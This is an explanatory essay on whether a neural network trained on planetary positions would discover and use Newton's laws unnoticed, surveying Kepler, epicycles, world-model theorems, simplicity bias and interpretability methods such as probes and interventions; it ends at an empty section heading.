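# Could a machine-learning system discover a physical model such as the Newtonian solar system and use it without anyone noticing?

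## What is the thought experiment, and what does it claim?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in numbers, such as a planet's position on each of the last hundred nights, and outputs others, such as its position tomorrow. The weights start at random values. A training program then compares the network's output with the right answer, adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this thousands or millions of times. If the task is to predict the next item in a recorded sequence, the right answers come from the record. To get from input to output, the network computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. These change with every input, whereas the weights stay fixed after training.

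This procedure can produce a network that predicts very well without revealing how the network does it. The network may have memorised parts of its data or learned rules of thumb that happen to work, or its weights may encode something like a theory of what it predicts. Researchers call the last of these a "world model", meaning structure inside the network that represents the state of the system and how that state changes. For a planet, the state is its position and velocity together with the masses involved. Interpretability is the field that studies a network's weights and activations to find out what it computes.

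### Flint's planets

In *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* (June 2020), Alex Flint imagines a world that has invented machine learning but not Newtonian mechanics. Its people record the planets' positions in the sky over "a few hundred days" and use the record to train a recurrent neural network, a type that reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running summary as it goes. The trained network predicts the planets' positions many days ahead with high accuracy. That is enough for anyone who only wants the positions, but anyone who wants to know why the planets move as they do still has to work that out.

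Flint presumed that the network had "in some sense discovered Newtonian mechanics", because that is "surely the most compact way" to predict where planets will be far into the future. But nobody could read the laws off the network's weights, which might number in the millions, billions or trillions. Flint mentions only in passing that the people in the story also don't know they are looking for a law of gravity, which makes it harder to find.

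The story's record of three hundred days would cover more than three orbits of Mercury but less than three per cent of one orbit of Saturn, since NASA's *Orbits and Kepler's Laws* gives their periods as 88 and 10,759 days. Positions "across the sky" are also only directions seen from a moving Earth, whereas Newton's law is about distances. To find Newtonian mechanics from such a record, a network would have to work out the third dimension and the Earth's own motion. Flint does not discuss any of this, and his only argument for his presumption is the appeal to compactness.

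He did not need one for his purpose, which was to explain an idea of the AI researcher Paul Christiano. In *Inaccessible Information*, Christiano (2020) calls information accessible if people can check it directly, or if a system trained on checkable information would also supply it without extra work. (A network that learns to forecast tomorrow may also forecast next month, though Christiano thought this kind of transfer "dicey".) All other information is inaccessible. For example, "What will Alice say?" is accessible because one can wait and hear, but "What is Alice thinking?" is not. A network that predicts Alice's words may well represent something about her thoughts, because her thoughts help to explain her words, but nobody has the right answers needed to train it to report them. Similarly, people can check the positions of Flint's planets but not the laws. Rewarding the network for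 plausible explanations would not obviously help, since a plausible explanation may be false.

Christiano was not very worried about scientific hypotheses, because he considered them "usually extremely simple". He was more worried about knowledge that resembles intuition, such as an experienced programmer's sense that some code will be hard to maintain, which rests on many small regularities and can't be stated briefly. Newton's law of gravity fits on one line, so the solar system is a fairly easy test of whether people can recover what a network has learned, and success there would not necessarily carry over to messier subjects.

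Machine-learning engineers usually set up a large space of possible programs, choose a way of scoring them, and let a computer search for one that scores well. The score depends only on outputs, so two programs that give the same outputs for different reasons get the same score. Flint therefore read Christiano's essay as a fairly general argument against judging a system by its inputs and outputs alone. Rohin Shah reported this reading that month in the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of research on making AI systems do what people intend. The story about the planets also raises the more basic question of whether the program would contain Newton's laws at all, which Flint took as settled.

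### Two ways to predict a planet

One commenter on the post called Flint's presumption "entirely unrealistic". The commenter argued that people have had models that predict the positions of stars since ancient times, and that the network might just as well arrive at something similar for the planets. In that case, it would not be using Newtonian mechanics.

The history is, if anything, kinder to the objection than the commenter realised, because the ancients had a scheme for the planets as well. In the second century Claudius Ptolemy worked out a standard model with a stationary Earth at the centre of everything. It did not quite fit the motion of Mars, as NASA notes, and a defender of Flint could reply that "highly accurate" predictions ask for more than Ptolemy could give. That reply does not work against Johannes Kepler. Early in the seventeenth century Kepler took on the problem of Mars,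 using the observations of the astronomer Tycho Brahe, and found three regularities:

- Each planet moves on an ellipse, a flattened circle, with the Sun at one of its two foci (a point off the centre).
- The line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, so the planet moves fastest where it is closest to the Sun.
- The square of the time a planet takes to go round is proportional to the cube of half the ellipse's long axis. With the Earth's year and the Earth's distance as units, p² = a³. Saturn takes about 29.5 years, which puts it about 9.5 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is.

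These rules say where a planet will be, to great accuracy, and they contain no gravity. Kepler did not know about it.

Isaac Newton supplied the cause in 1687. Every body attracts every other with a force

F = G·m₁·m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant of nature. Doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. Newton's second law of motion, F = ma, then turns the force into an acceleration, meaning a change of velocity. For a planet of mass m and a Sun of mass M, the planet's own mass cancels out and the acceleration is GM/r², towards the Sun. At Saturn's distance that is about a ninetieth of what it is at the Earth's. Left alone, a planet would travel in a straight line; as NASA Earth Observatory's *The Science* explains, the Sun's constant pull bends that line into an ellipse. Kepler's rules come out as consequences.

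A network could in principle predict a planet's position using either a Keplerian or a Newtonian model. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) compares the two. A Keplerian model fits an ellipse to all the available past positions and continues the curve. A Newtonian model, given short time steps, needs only the planet's last two positions, because the difference between them gives the velocity. It moves the planet in a straight line by as much as it moved in the last step, shifts it towards the Sun by (GM/r²)·Δt², where Δt is the length of the step, and then repeats the procedure from the new position.

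For one light planet orbiting one heavy star, Kepler's ellipses and Newton's law give the same path, so even perfect predictions of that path can't distinguish them. But unlike Kepler's ellipses, Newton's law also gives the mass of a star from the motion of whatever orbits it, and it covers the tides and the fall of an apple as well as the orbit of the Moon. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) describe the move from Kepler to Newton as the step from predicting a sequence to understanding the mechanism behind it, and they looked for the same step in a network. Their experiment closely resembles Flint's story, with simulated solar systems in place of the night sky and a transformer in place of his recurrent network. A transformer, the general-purpose design behind today's language models, also predicts the next item in a sequence, but it can consult the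 earlier items directly instead of relying on a running summary of them.

### Four claims in one story

The claim that a network has discovered Newton's mechanics is therefore about how it reaches its answers, not how good they are. Flint's short passage contains four claims of this kind, and any one of them could be false while some of the others are true.

Flint claims that the network forms the physical model. Good prediction alone does not establish this, both because of Kepler and because a lookup table can also predict well. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, point out that a programmer could predict every position in a game of tic-tac-toe perfectly with a table that lists each sequence of moves and the resulting board. It would be odd to say that the table has a model of the game. They therefore require that a simple function, such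 as a weighted sum, can turn the network's internal activations into a simplified description of the world. Their definition deliberately covers only the current state, not how it changes. Flint's claim needs both, since a network might hold the exact position and velocity of every planet and still never compute anything like a force.

The system discovers the model without its designers building it in. Flint's astronomers could hardly build it in, since they have no law of gravity. Modern researchers do have one, and they choose what the network receives and how its parts fit together. They can build in more or less of the model, and how much a discovery counts for depends on how much of it was there at the start. Liu and colleagues describe earlier "AI physicist" systems that recovered laws of nature with the help of strong assumptions about the subject. A designer who supplies the form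 of the force equation has provided most of the answer, while one who arranges only that nearby points in space look similar to the network has provided much less, though still something.

The thought experiment claims that the network uses the model to predict, which requires more than containing it. Li and colleagues describe a network whose activations fall into two parts. One part contains a world model, but the later stages of the computation use only the other. A researcher could recover the planet's state from such a network very precisely, yet the world model would play no role in the prediction. To show that it does play a role, the researcher has to change the relevant activations and see whether the forecast changes to match.

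"Unnoticed" here means that people who inspect the network do not recognise the physical model in it. Anyone can print out every weight and activation, and the claim does not require a system with any motive to deceive. Suppose an astronomer in Flint's world finds an activation that falls to a quarter whenever a planet's distance from the Sun doubles. A reader of Newton would find this striking, but someone with no notion of a force between the Sun and the planets may have no reason to look twice at one number among thousands.

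Flint himself claimed less than this. He wrote that people could not "just read off" the laws, which is true of almost anything in a large network, and he went on to ask how they might find them. The claim that specialists with good tools would also miss the model is much stronger, because they are better placed to find it than someone staring at a list of weights. It is also harder to test. If a search finds nothing, the searchers may have lacked the concept they needed, or the network may have been fitting ellipses rather than using Newton's laws.

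## Does predicting the planets require Newton's laws?

Flint's presumption in *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* rests on the compactness of Newton's mechanics, which the commenter also doubted. The rivals to Newton's law are old and well understood, so calculating how accurate each one is and counting the numbers it needs can partly settle the question.

### Mars from circles

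Greek astronomers described a planet's path using circles. In the simplest scheme, the planet moves steadily round a small circle, called an epicycle, while the centre of that circle moves steadily round a large one. Mars is a fairly hard case because its orbit is less circular than that of any other planet except Mercury. Its eccentricity e, which measures how far an ellipse departs from a circle, is 0.093, compared with 0 for a circle.

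Let a be half the long axis of the ellipse, and let M be an angle that grows at a constant rate and gains 360 degrees in each orbit. Seen from the Sun, the position z of Mars in the plane of its orbit is then, to a first approximation,

z/a = exp(iM) − 3e/2 + (e/2)·exp(2iM)

Here exp(iM) is the position, at angle M, of a point moving round a circle of radius 1. The formula describes one large circle, shifted sideways by 0.14 of its radius so that the Sun is off-centre, and one small circle, with 0.047 times the radius, that turns twice as fast. It leaves out terms in e² and higher powers, so its largest error is about e², or 0.009 of a. Seen from the Sun, the predicted direction of Mars is wrong by at most about a sixth of a degree, a third of the width of the full Moon in our sky.

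More circles reduce the error. Keeping the terms in e² makes the large circle slightly smaller and adds two small ones, one that turns three times per orbit and one that turns backwards. The largest error drops to about 0.0005a. Each further power of e adds two more circles and cuts the error roughly tenfold again.

Gallavotti (2008), in *Quasi periodic motions from Hipparchus to Kolmogorov*, shows that any motion made up of steady rotations can be built from circular motions. It can be written as a Fourier series, which is a sum of simple waves, and each term is a circle. By Gallavotti's count, Ptolemy used 43 basic circular motions for the whole system of the world. Copernicus first hoped to manage with 34 but later needed several more. In Gallavotti's account, Kepler recognised that his predecessors had been assembling the series of an ellipse term by term.

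A network that tracked a few steadily advancing angles and added up their sines could therefore predict Mars very well without representing any force. Gallavotti imagines a similar case, in which a scientist a thousand years from now finds a copy of the *American Astronomical Almanac*, a yearly book of tables. The scientist would be astonished at how correct the tables were, but would find it very difficult, if not impossible, to derive even Kepler's laws from them.

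### Counting the numbers

Each planet has five terms (the offset, the large circle and three small ones), and each term needs a size and a starting angle. With the period and two angles for the tilt of the orbit, that makes 13 numbers per planet. A Keplerian model needs six: the size and eccentricity of the ellipse, three angles for its orientation, and the planet's starting position on it. It also needs one number per star to relate the sizes of the orbits to their periods. A Newtonian model needs six numbers per planet too, three for the starting position and three for the starting velocity, plus the mass of the star and, if the planet has neighbours to pull on, the planet's own mass.

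| Model | One planet | Eight planets round one star | 1,000 such systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circles, five terms per planet | 13 | 104 | 104,000 |
| Kepler's ellipses | 7 | 49 | 49,000 |
| Newton's law | 7 | 57 | 57,000 |

A description of one planet's motion is no shorter with Newton's law than with Kepler's ellipses. For eight planets it is longer, because Newton's law also requires the planets' masses. The rules add little to the length in either case, since each takes a few lines. A description using circles is about twice as long as one using ellipses, but that is hardly enough to rule out circles in a network with millions of weights.

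The last column shows how much storage it takes to record every planet separately. A network trained on a thousand systems doesn't have to do this, because it can work out a planet's numbers from the past positions it receives and keep only the method in its weights. Training on many systems therefore favours learning a method over memorising a table. But fitting an ellipse is also a method, so this doesn't favour Newton's laws over Kepler's.

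### What the extra numbers buy

Including the eight planets' masses makes predictions more accurate because the planets pull on one another, which moves them off Kepler's ellipses. For example, five orbits of Jupiter take about 21,660 days and two orbits of Saturn about 21,520, so the two planets keep meeting in nearly the same places, and small pulls add up for centuries before they cancel. The resulting shift, called the great inequality, carries Saturn up to about 0.8 degrees ahead of or behind its place on an undisturbed ellipse, and Jupiter up to about 0.3 degrees, in a cycle of nearly 900 years.

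Over centuries, a purely Keplerian forecast of Saturn's position develops an error larger than the Moon's apparent width, while a Newtonian forecast does not. Flint's 300-day record is far too short to show this difference. Saturn moves only ten degrees in that time, and the great inequality can shift it by at most 0.005 degrees. Nearly all of that shift would look like a very slightly different speed along an ordinary ellipse. Over so short an arc, a slightly altered ellipse would also account for most of the effect of faster disturbances.

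The record covers several orbits of Mercury, so it could well distinguish an ellipse from a single circle. It could also reveal Kepler's third law, but a network that applied that law directly would predict just as well as one that derived it from a force. A network trained on three hundred nights of ordinary observations would gain nothing by also modeling the planets' pulls on each other.

Even a network trained on many centuries of records would not strictly have to use Newton's law. A sum of circular motions can also reproduce the disturbances that planets cause in one another's orbits, if it includes extra circles whose speeds combine those of several planets. As Gallavotti recounts, Laplace described the whole solar system this way, including the planets' mutual pulls. Work that Andrei Kolmogorov began in the 1950s implies that, where the disturbances are weak, a sum of steady rotations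 can follow any such motion for a long time. A model that doesn't use Newton's law, however, has to fit the radii and speeds of these circles to a long record instead of calculating them.

Newton's law has the greatest advantage over a model built from circles in cases that nobody has recorded. Gallavotti notes that Greek astronomers worked from actual observations and could not conceive of studying, for example, a solar system with orbits of other sizes. Newton's mechanics made such questions routine. Neither a probe swinging past Jupiter nor a planet orbiting two stars follows a fixed ellipse, but the same force law covers both, given the masses and the starting positions and velocities. In the nineteenth century, astronomers used the law to discover Neptune from its pull on Uranus. A model built from circles would have fitted the irregularities in Uranus's motion by adding a few more circles,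 without revealing another planet.

### What past positions determine

Another argument for Flint's presumption would start from the information in the data. A single position does not show which way a planet is moving. *One-Step Next-Latent Prediction Is Not a World Model* (2026) proves that no predictor, however it is trained, can recover a missing part of the state from one observation. Several observations can be enough, and in 1981 the mathematician Floris Takens proved a general theorem about when they are.

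Suppose the possible states of a system form a smooth space of d dimensions, and an observer measures one quantity at equal intervals. *Modeling Nonlinear Dynamics from Videos* (2024) states that, for almost any choice of quantity and interval, each list of 2d + 1 successive measurements corresponds to exactly one state, and the correspondence is smooth in both directions. A planet on a known ellipse has d = 1, because its position on the ellipse determines its state, so three measurements of one coordinate are enough. If the planet may have any position and velocity in a plane, d = 4 and the number rises to nine. The interval must not match the system's period, because measurements taken exactly once per orbit would all be the same. The original theorem also assumes measurements without noise.

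Networks trained to predict one variable of a system do seem to use information about the variables they can't see. In *Delay Embedding Theory of Neural Sequence Models*, Ostrow, Eisen and Fiete (2024) trained small transformers on the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos with three variables. The networks saw only one variable, with noise added, and learned to predict its next value. The researchers then trained separate programs to read the two hidden variables from the networks' activations. These readings became more accurate as the networks' training went on. Across all the networks, including some of a second design, those whose activations gave more accurate readings also tended to predict better, with a correlation of 0.76.

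So a network that predicts planets well from past positions may be expected to carry their state in some form, but that doesn't mean it has a law. Takens's theorem fixes the state only up to a smooth change of coordinates. A network might hold the sum and the difference of a planet's position and velocity, or something much more tangled, and still satisfy the theorem. The list of past positions also satisfies it, without any computation by the network. A transformer can look back at that list at every step, so it doesn't have to compress it. *Textual Belief States for World Models* (2026) points out that, in general, prediction directly from history can be accurate without any compact state. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trains a transformer's internal numbers to summarise all of the past that matters by also requiring that the summary at one step,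 together with the next observation, determine the summary at the following step.

How the state changes is a separate matter. It follows from the theorem that some function takes each window of observations to the next one. *Numerical Model Construction with Closed Observables* (2015) calls this function G. The theorem establishes that G exists and leaves open how anyone might compute it. The Keplerian and the Newtonian model are two ways to do so, and for a lone planet they give the same G, so no amount of information about the state can favour one over the other. (How far back a network can look does affect which of them it learns.)

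### Theorems about capable agents

Two theorems from researchers at Google DeepMind at first seem to prove Flint right. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent competent at a wide enough range of goals must contain a world model. An agent here is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of goals, and a world model is a good estimate of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.

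They assume a world with finitely many states, in which every state is reachable from every other and the rules never change. The agent sees the full state. It can handle goals that consist of up to n sub-goals in sequence, and its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. The proof is a recipe for extracting the model from the agent's choices. An observer offers the agent two alternative goals, both of which require it to take a certain action in a certain state many times over. It succeeds at one goal if a particular outcome follows at most k times, and at the other if the outcome follows more often than that. The agent's opening move shows which goal it is going for. By raising k until the choice flips, the observer learns how likely the outcome is. If the true probability is P, the error of this estimate is at most

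√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For a probability of 0.5 and a perfect agent, this is 0.1 when n is 51 and 0.05 when n is 201. Agents that can pursue longer plans must therefore contain more accurate models.

The recipe cannot be applied to a network that only predicts, because such a network has no actions or goals. Richens and colleagues also prove that their result depends on planning. Nobody can extract anything about the world's transition probabilities from an agent that is perfect at goals one step ahead, and only at those. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state and to agents that act partly at random, but these agents still have goals. If the definition of a world model leaves out actions, it covers any function that gives the next state accurately, so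 a good predictor has one by definition, whether it works with forces or with circles. The theorem also concerns what an agent's choices reveal, and Richens and colleagues note that it does not show that the agent uses the model, for example to plan.

The other theorem, from *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), does cover prediction. It applies to tasks in which the agent's decision does not affect the quantities that matter, such as labelling an image or making a forecast. It assumes that the agent makes the best possible decisions both in the world as it is and after any change to any of the world's variables, provided someone tells it what has changed. For almost all such tasks, one can then work out the full causal structure behind the outcome, including the probabilities, from the agent's decisions. If its decisions are slightly worse than the best,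 one can work out the structure approximately.

For the planets, the assumption would require a forecaster to still get Saturn right after the Sun had lost half its mass or Jupiter had moved inwards. Such a forecaster must have captured how Saturn's motion depends on the Sun and on Jupiter. This is a demanding assumption, and Flint's network is trained on a single solar system that nobody interferes with and never tested on another during training. A network trained on many simulated systems with different stars comes closer, but it still covers only some of the possible changes. Richens and Everitt expect that correspondingly less of the causal structure can be recovered from a system robust to fewer changes. In any case, their theorem recovers only how one quantity depends on another, which a large table could store as well as a formula could.

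### Does training favour the simple model?

If both models predict the data, the training process determines which one the network learns. There is good evidence that training favours simple functions. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) studied the roughly 3 × 10³⁸ functions that take seven yes-or-no inputs and return yes or no. The researchers set a network's weights at random a hundred million times and recorded which function it computed each time. Simple functions appeared far more often than complex ones. They counted a function as simple if a standard compression method could greatly shorten the list of its outputs. They then trained networks on half of the 128 possible inputs and tested them on the rest. The networks did well if the true function was simple and badly if it was very complex.

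This evidence partly supports Flint's view and partly weakens it. It makes memorisation less likely when the data have a simple pattern. But the networks in these experiments most often learned a function simpler than the true one. A system with the same bias might well learn only ellipses, or a few circles, in a world that obeys Newton's laws.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a rule for when a learner should move on to the more complex model. They treat learning as an attempt to describe the data in as few bits as possible. The total cost of a model is

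L + N·D

where L is the length of the model, N is the number of observations, and D is the number of extra bits per observation that the model's imperfect predictions cost. With few observations the shorter model wins even if it predicts worse. The longer one takes over when N is large enough for its better predictions to pay for its length. They tested this with images of handwritten digits, in which colour was an easy but unreliable clue to the answer and the shape of the digit a harder and better one. Small training sets produced networks that relied on colour, and larger ones produced networks that relied on shape. Across all their experiments, which included a second kind of clue, the predicted and the actual switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

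To apply the rule to Flint's case, suppose that encoding the eight planetary masses takes 100 bits, and that knowing them saves a thousandth of a bit per observation. Newton's model would then need 100,000 observations to save as many bits as the masses take. Seven planets on three hundred nights provide 2,100 observations. Both bit figures are invented, but a saving close to zero is realistic for so short a record.

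Khoo, Rajiv and colleagues (2023) found the same trade-off for Mars in *Celestial Machine Learning*. They applied symbolic regression, an automatic search for short formulas that reproduce given numbers, to two years of positions to find a formula for the distance between Mars and the Sun. The search returned formulas ranging from short and rough to long and accurate. In one run, the shortest had a complexity score of 12 and was the inverse cosine of a tenth of one of the Sun's coordinates as seen from Mars, which has no physical meaning. The first formula that resembled an ellipse scored 64 and fitted better. Which of the two is "the most compact way" to predict Mars depends on how accurate the prediction has to be.

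It also depends on what counts as short for a network, which need not be what is short on paper. Marty and colleagues estimate a model's length from the number of examples a network needs to learn it, so the same law can be long for one network design and short for another. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, measure complexity by how much a function's output rises and falls between one input and another. They traced the usual preference for simplicity largely to one component, the ReLU, which passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. When they had a program design a replacement for each dataset, results hardly improved on image classification but improved clearly on tasks where the answer is a number, as it would be for a planet's coordinate. The better networks computed more complex functions. *There Will Be a Scientific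 Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists among its open problems which notion of complexity training generally keeps low, if any.

Basic neural networks built from ReLUs may be especially poorly suited to representing Newton's law. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) explains that such a network can only compute functions made of flat pieces joined at their edges. It therefore has to approximate a force that falls off as 1/r² with many short straight segments, and a closer approximation takes more of them. Physicists can write the formula on one line because they have symbols for division and squaring, operations that the network doesn't start with.

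## What would show that a network holds a physical model and uses it?

Whether a network "has" physics depends partly on how much the word demands. The philosopher Freeborn sets the bar deliberately low. On his account, a system systematically understands some property of a target, such as the position of Mars, if it meets four conditions:

- Part of the system works as an adequate model of the target, meaning one good enough for the purpose.
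- The model follows the property without memorising it.
- Stable links, which Freeborn calls bridge principles, connect the model's terms to the target. In a network they include the rule that turns observations into input numbers and the rule that turns output numbers back into a place in the sky.
- The system can use the model to derive roughly correct predictions.

The last condition concerns what the system does by itself. If a researcher later builds a tool that reads Mars's velocity from the activations, the reading is evidence about the network but plays no part in its predictions. To check for memorising, Freeborn suggests changing something that should make no difference to the physics. For instance, one could rotate a whole simulated solar system by thirty degrees and see whether the forecast rotates by the same angle and otherwise stays the same.

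Freeborn also separates tacit from symbolic understanding. A physicist can catch a ball without solving Newton's equations because something in her brain tracks it well enough to guide her hand, and this understanding is tacit. It becomes symbolic when she writes the equations down, and only then can other people inspect it and build on it. Flint's astronomers would at best have a machine with something like tacit understanding.

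Freeborn tests his account on an imagined device from Kepler's day, a mechanical neural network that an inventor presents to Emperor Rudolf II. He programmed two versions and used Tycho's observations of Mars, chiefly twelve oppositions (moments when Mars stands opposite the Sun in the sky). One version goes straight from the date to a position by fitting curves made of straight pieces. The other adjusts the features of an ellipse, then uses fixed geometry to calculate where Mars would appear from the Earth. Neither version includes a force. The ellipse-fitter found an eccentricity of 0.096 and a period of 687.05 days, against modern values of 0.093 and 687. Freeborn credits the curve-fitter with a minimal understanding and the ellipse-fitter with more, though he concedes that the designer had supplied the ellipse. The credit for the curve-fitter seems generous, since oppositions of Mars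 come more than two years apart and a curve through so few points would miss most of what Mars does in between.

Freeborn hypothesises from this and other cases that networks' understanding is real but fractured, meaning that they tend to learn a patchwork of rules, each reliable on part of the data, in variables that do not match the natural ones. A flexible network can fit a patchwork, and because training proceeds by small improvements, it may well produce one before it finds a general rule. Once the error is low, training does little to reorganise the network. To tell a patchwork from a unified theory, Freeborn borrows a criterion from the philosopher Ioannis Votsis, which is that evidence for one part of a unified theory supports the others. Success with Mars would then be a reason to trust the forecast for Saturn, whereas each part of a patchwork is supported only by its own data.

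Philip Kitcher sets a stricter standard for understanding. According to Freeborn, Kitcher holds that science advances understanding by deriving many phenomena from the same few patterns of reasoning, which leaves fewer facts that people must simply accept. Yunus Prasetya applied this standard to neural networks in 2022 and concluded that they resist genuine explanation, because each trained network needs its own enormously complex derivation. The philosophers Erasmus and Brunet replied that something can explain without unifying as much as Newton's mechanics does. They have a point about the word "explain", but Kitcher's standard is more useful for the planets. A sum of circles fitted to the motion of Mars passes Freeborn's test because it is compact and predicts well without memorising, but it can't be used to predict how an apple falls.

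### Reading a quantity out of the activations

The most common test is the linear probe. A researcher runs many inputs through a trained network, records the activations, and looks for a weighted sum of them that reproduces a known quantity, such as a planet's distance from its star. She then tests the same weights on new inputs. The usual score, R², is the share of the quantity's variation that the probe reproduces. It is 1 for a perfect reading and 0 for a probe that does no better than always predicting the average. A high score shows that a weighted sum can extract the information from the activations, but not that the network worked it out or that later parts of the network use it.

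Information found inside a network may already have been in its input. Li and colleagues therefore call a world model "learned" only if it can't be read from the input by a function as simple as the one that reads it from the network's activations. Language models, for example, contain a rough map of the world in their activations, but counts of which words occur near each other also contain some geography, so finding the map does not by itself show that the network learned it. A similar problem arises with the output. A network trained to report a planet's position must contain that position somewhere, so finding it there is unsurprising. Li and colleagues therefore call a model "emergent" only if no simple function could recover it from the output.

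The probe may also have learned the answers itself instead of reading them from the network. Even a weighted sum of thousands of activations can fit a great deal by chance, and more flexible probes can fit more. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed checking for this with control tasks, in which the researcher replaces the correct answers with random ones and fits the probe again. If the probe does nearly as well, its success on the real task is weak evidence about the network.

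Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) give an example of the same danger in *The Observer Effect in World Models*. They studied networks trained to predict simulated supernova explosions, none of which predicted well. A linear probe for the gas's internal energy was off by 140 per cent on average. When the researchers retrained a whole network to report the energy, the average error fell to 18 per cent. The network had learned about energy during the retraining, so anyone who saw only the second figure would have wrongly concluded that the original network already represented it.

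Another check is to run the same test on a network that has not been trained on the original task. Vafa and colleagues tested whether networks treat two sequences of moves in the board game Othello alike when both lead to the same board. A transformer trained on 20 million games scored 0.703 out of 1, but an untrained transformer scored 0.708, so the trained network's score is not evidence of partial success. Training did raise the score of an older recurrent design, from 0.228 to 0.632.

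A low probe score is weak evidence that a network lacks a quantity, because the network may store it in a form that no weighted sum can extract.

### Trying the network on new cases

An out-of-distribution test evaluates the network on cases outside the range of its training data, such as stars heavier than any in that data. Success makes memorisation unlikely and shows that whatever the network learned extends at least that far, but it does not show that the network learned Newton's law. A Keplerian model can infer the orbital period from past positions, so it could also predict orbits around heavier stars.

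A better test would distinguish a Keplerian network from a Newtonian one by suddenly knocking a planet onto a new path halfway through the record. The Keplerian network's predictions will go wrong and recover only as new positions outweigh the old, while the Newtonian network's will recover almost at once.

Failure is also hard to interpret. Freeborn's physicist has a good model of flying balls but would probably fail to catch one on the Moon. The phrase "outside the training data" is also imprecise. Freeborn cites work by Randall Balestriero and colleagues, who showed that when inputs consist of a hundred or more numbers, almost every new input lies outside the region that the training examples span. A researcher therefore has to say which quantity was outside its usual range, and by how much.

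### Changing the activations

Changing a network's activations while keeping its input the same tests whether the network uses the information they contain. The results often differ from what probes suggest. For *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?* (2024), Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark trained 25 small transformers on a very simple task. Each series contained pairs of numbers related by y = w·x, with a different hidden w for each series, and the network had to give y for a new x. Most of the larger networks contained w in a readable form. The researchers then overwrote the activations so that they encoded w = 0.5 for every series. The outputs fully matched this new value in 4 networks and partly matched it in 5, and the intervention failed in the other 16. Some networks stored the square of w, and their outputs corresponded to either 0.5 or −0.5, which have the same square.

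A network can do this task without computing w. Given one pair (x₁, y₁) and a new x₂, it can divide x₂ by x₁ and multiply the result by y₁, which gives the same answer.

Kantamneni and colleagues then studied another 25 transformers that had to predict the next position and velocity of a weight bouncing on a spring. They compared three of the step-by-step methods physicists use for this, each of which calculates its own table of four numbers. The matrix exponential gives the exact next state, and the other two approximate it. The researchers probed for each table, checked how much of the activations' variation it could account for, and then replaced the activations with ones rebuilt from the table alone.

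| Method | Best probe score for its table (R²) | Most variation in activations it accounts for (R²) | Networks that still beat guessing after the replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear multistep | 0.66 | 0.42 | 44% |
| Taylor expansion | 0.67 | 0.53 | 44% |
| Matrix exponential | 0.84 | 0.78 | 72% |

Probes alone would have supported all three methods to some degree. The interventions favoured the matrix exponential more clearly than the percentages suggest, because it also left by far the smallest errors. The researchers also rebuilt the activations for a different time step, and the networks' predictions matched the new step best when the rebuilding used the matrix exponential. However, all the evidence became much weaker when the researchers added friction to the spring.

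Interventions can also mislead. The changed activations may form a combination that never occurs in normal use and so break the network. Li and colleagues point out that a transformer may read and write the same information at several layers, in which case changing it at one layer may have no effect even though the network relies on it. Even when an intervention works, the quantity it changes may determine only part of the output. Li and colleagues call a world model causally complete only if its value alone determines the network's entire output.

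The difference between information a network holds and information it uses also matters to engineers who want better forecasts. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained orbit-predicting transformers to report physical quantities as a side task. Reporting a quantity more accurately did not necessarily make long forecasts more reliable. Training on angular momentum, which measures a planet's turning motion about its star and stays constant along an orbit, did improve the forecasts. But the network did not use the reported value to make them, so the side task must have changed something else they depended on.

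### Formulas and algorithms

Symbolic regression can turn a probe's readings into a formula. If the formula is short and still holds on new cases, the readings follow a law that people can write down. For a simulated turbulent gas, Internò and colleagues obtained E ≈ 1.48P, where E is the internal energy and P the pressure; the correct factor is 1.5. But the search returns a formula even when the readings follow no law. From the nearly worthless supernova readings it produced E ≈ 0.35 − 0.06/(P + 0.2), which makes no physical sense. When Vafa and colleagues applied symbolic regression to their transformer's predictions, they got a different, nonsensical law of gravity for each sample of solar systems. They also ran the search on the predictions of a program that had the true state, and it returned Newton's law, so the search did not cause the nonsensical results.

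The researcher also chooses which variables the search may use, and one who supplies two masses and the distance between them has already done much of Newton's work. The resulting formula summarizes the readings but doesn't show how the network produced them.

Causal abstraction tests whether a network follows a particular algorithm. The researcher writes down the algorithm, such as "find the distance to the star, work out the pull, adjust the velocity, move the planet", and pairs the result of each step with some part of the network. She runs the network on two solar systems, then repeats the first run with the activity of the part paired with the pull copied in from the second. If the pairing is right, the output should now show the first system's planet moving under the second system's pull. If the network's outputs match the algorithm's when the same swaps are made in both, for every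 step and across many pairs of systems, then the network's internal steps correspond to the algorithm's, at least on the cases tried.

Whether a match is evidence about the network depends on the translation between its activations and the algorithm's terms. A complex enough translation could calculate the pull from the planet's position by itself, even if the network did not. Li and colleagues' definition guards against this by allowing only simple functions, but it can miss a model that the network stores in a more complicated form.

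Even simple translations can support several explanations of one network. Kantamneni and colleagues built artificial activations from the matrix exponential alone, then ran their tests for the other two methods on them. The scores came close to those from the real networks. They therefore suspect that the traces of the other methods are by-products, although they cannot rule out that the networks combine methods.

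Orbits present the same difficulty. In a transformer that could look back over a hundred positions, Liu and colleagues could read the parameters of the ellipse with an R² of 0.998 and the gravitational force with an R² of about 0.9. The ellipse and the planet's position on it determine the acceleration, so a network that only fits ellipses might well contain an approximation of the force. Vafa and colleagues point out more generally that probes cannot show which description of the state a network uses when several are readable from it. Interventions can help researchers decide between explanations, but only those they have thought of.

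### A suspected force on the planet

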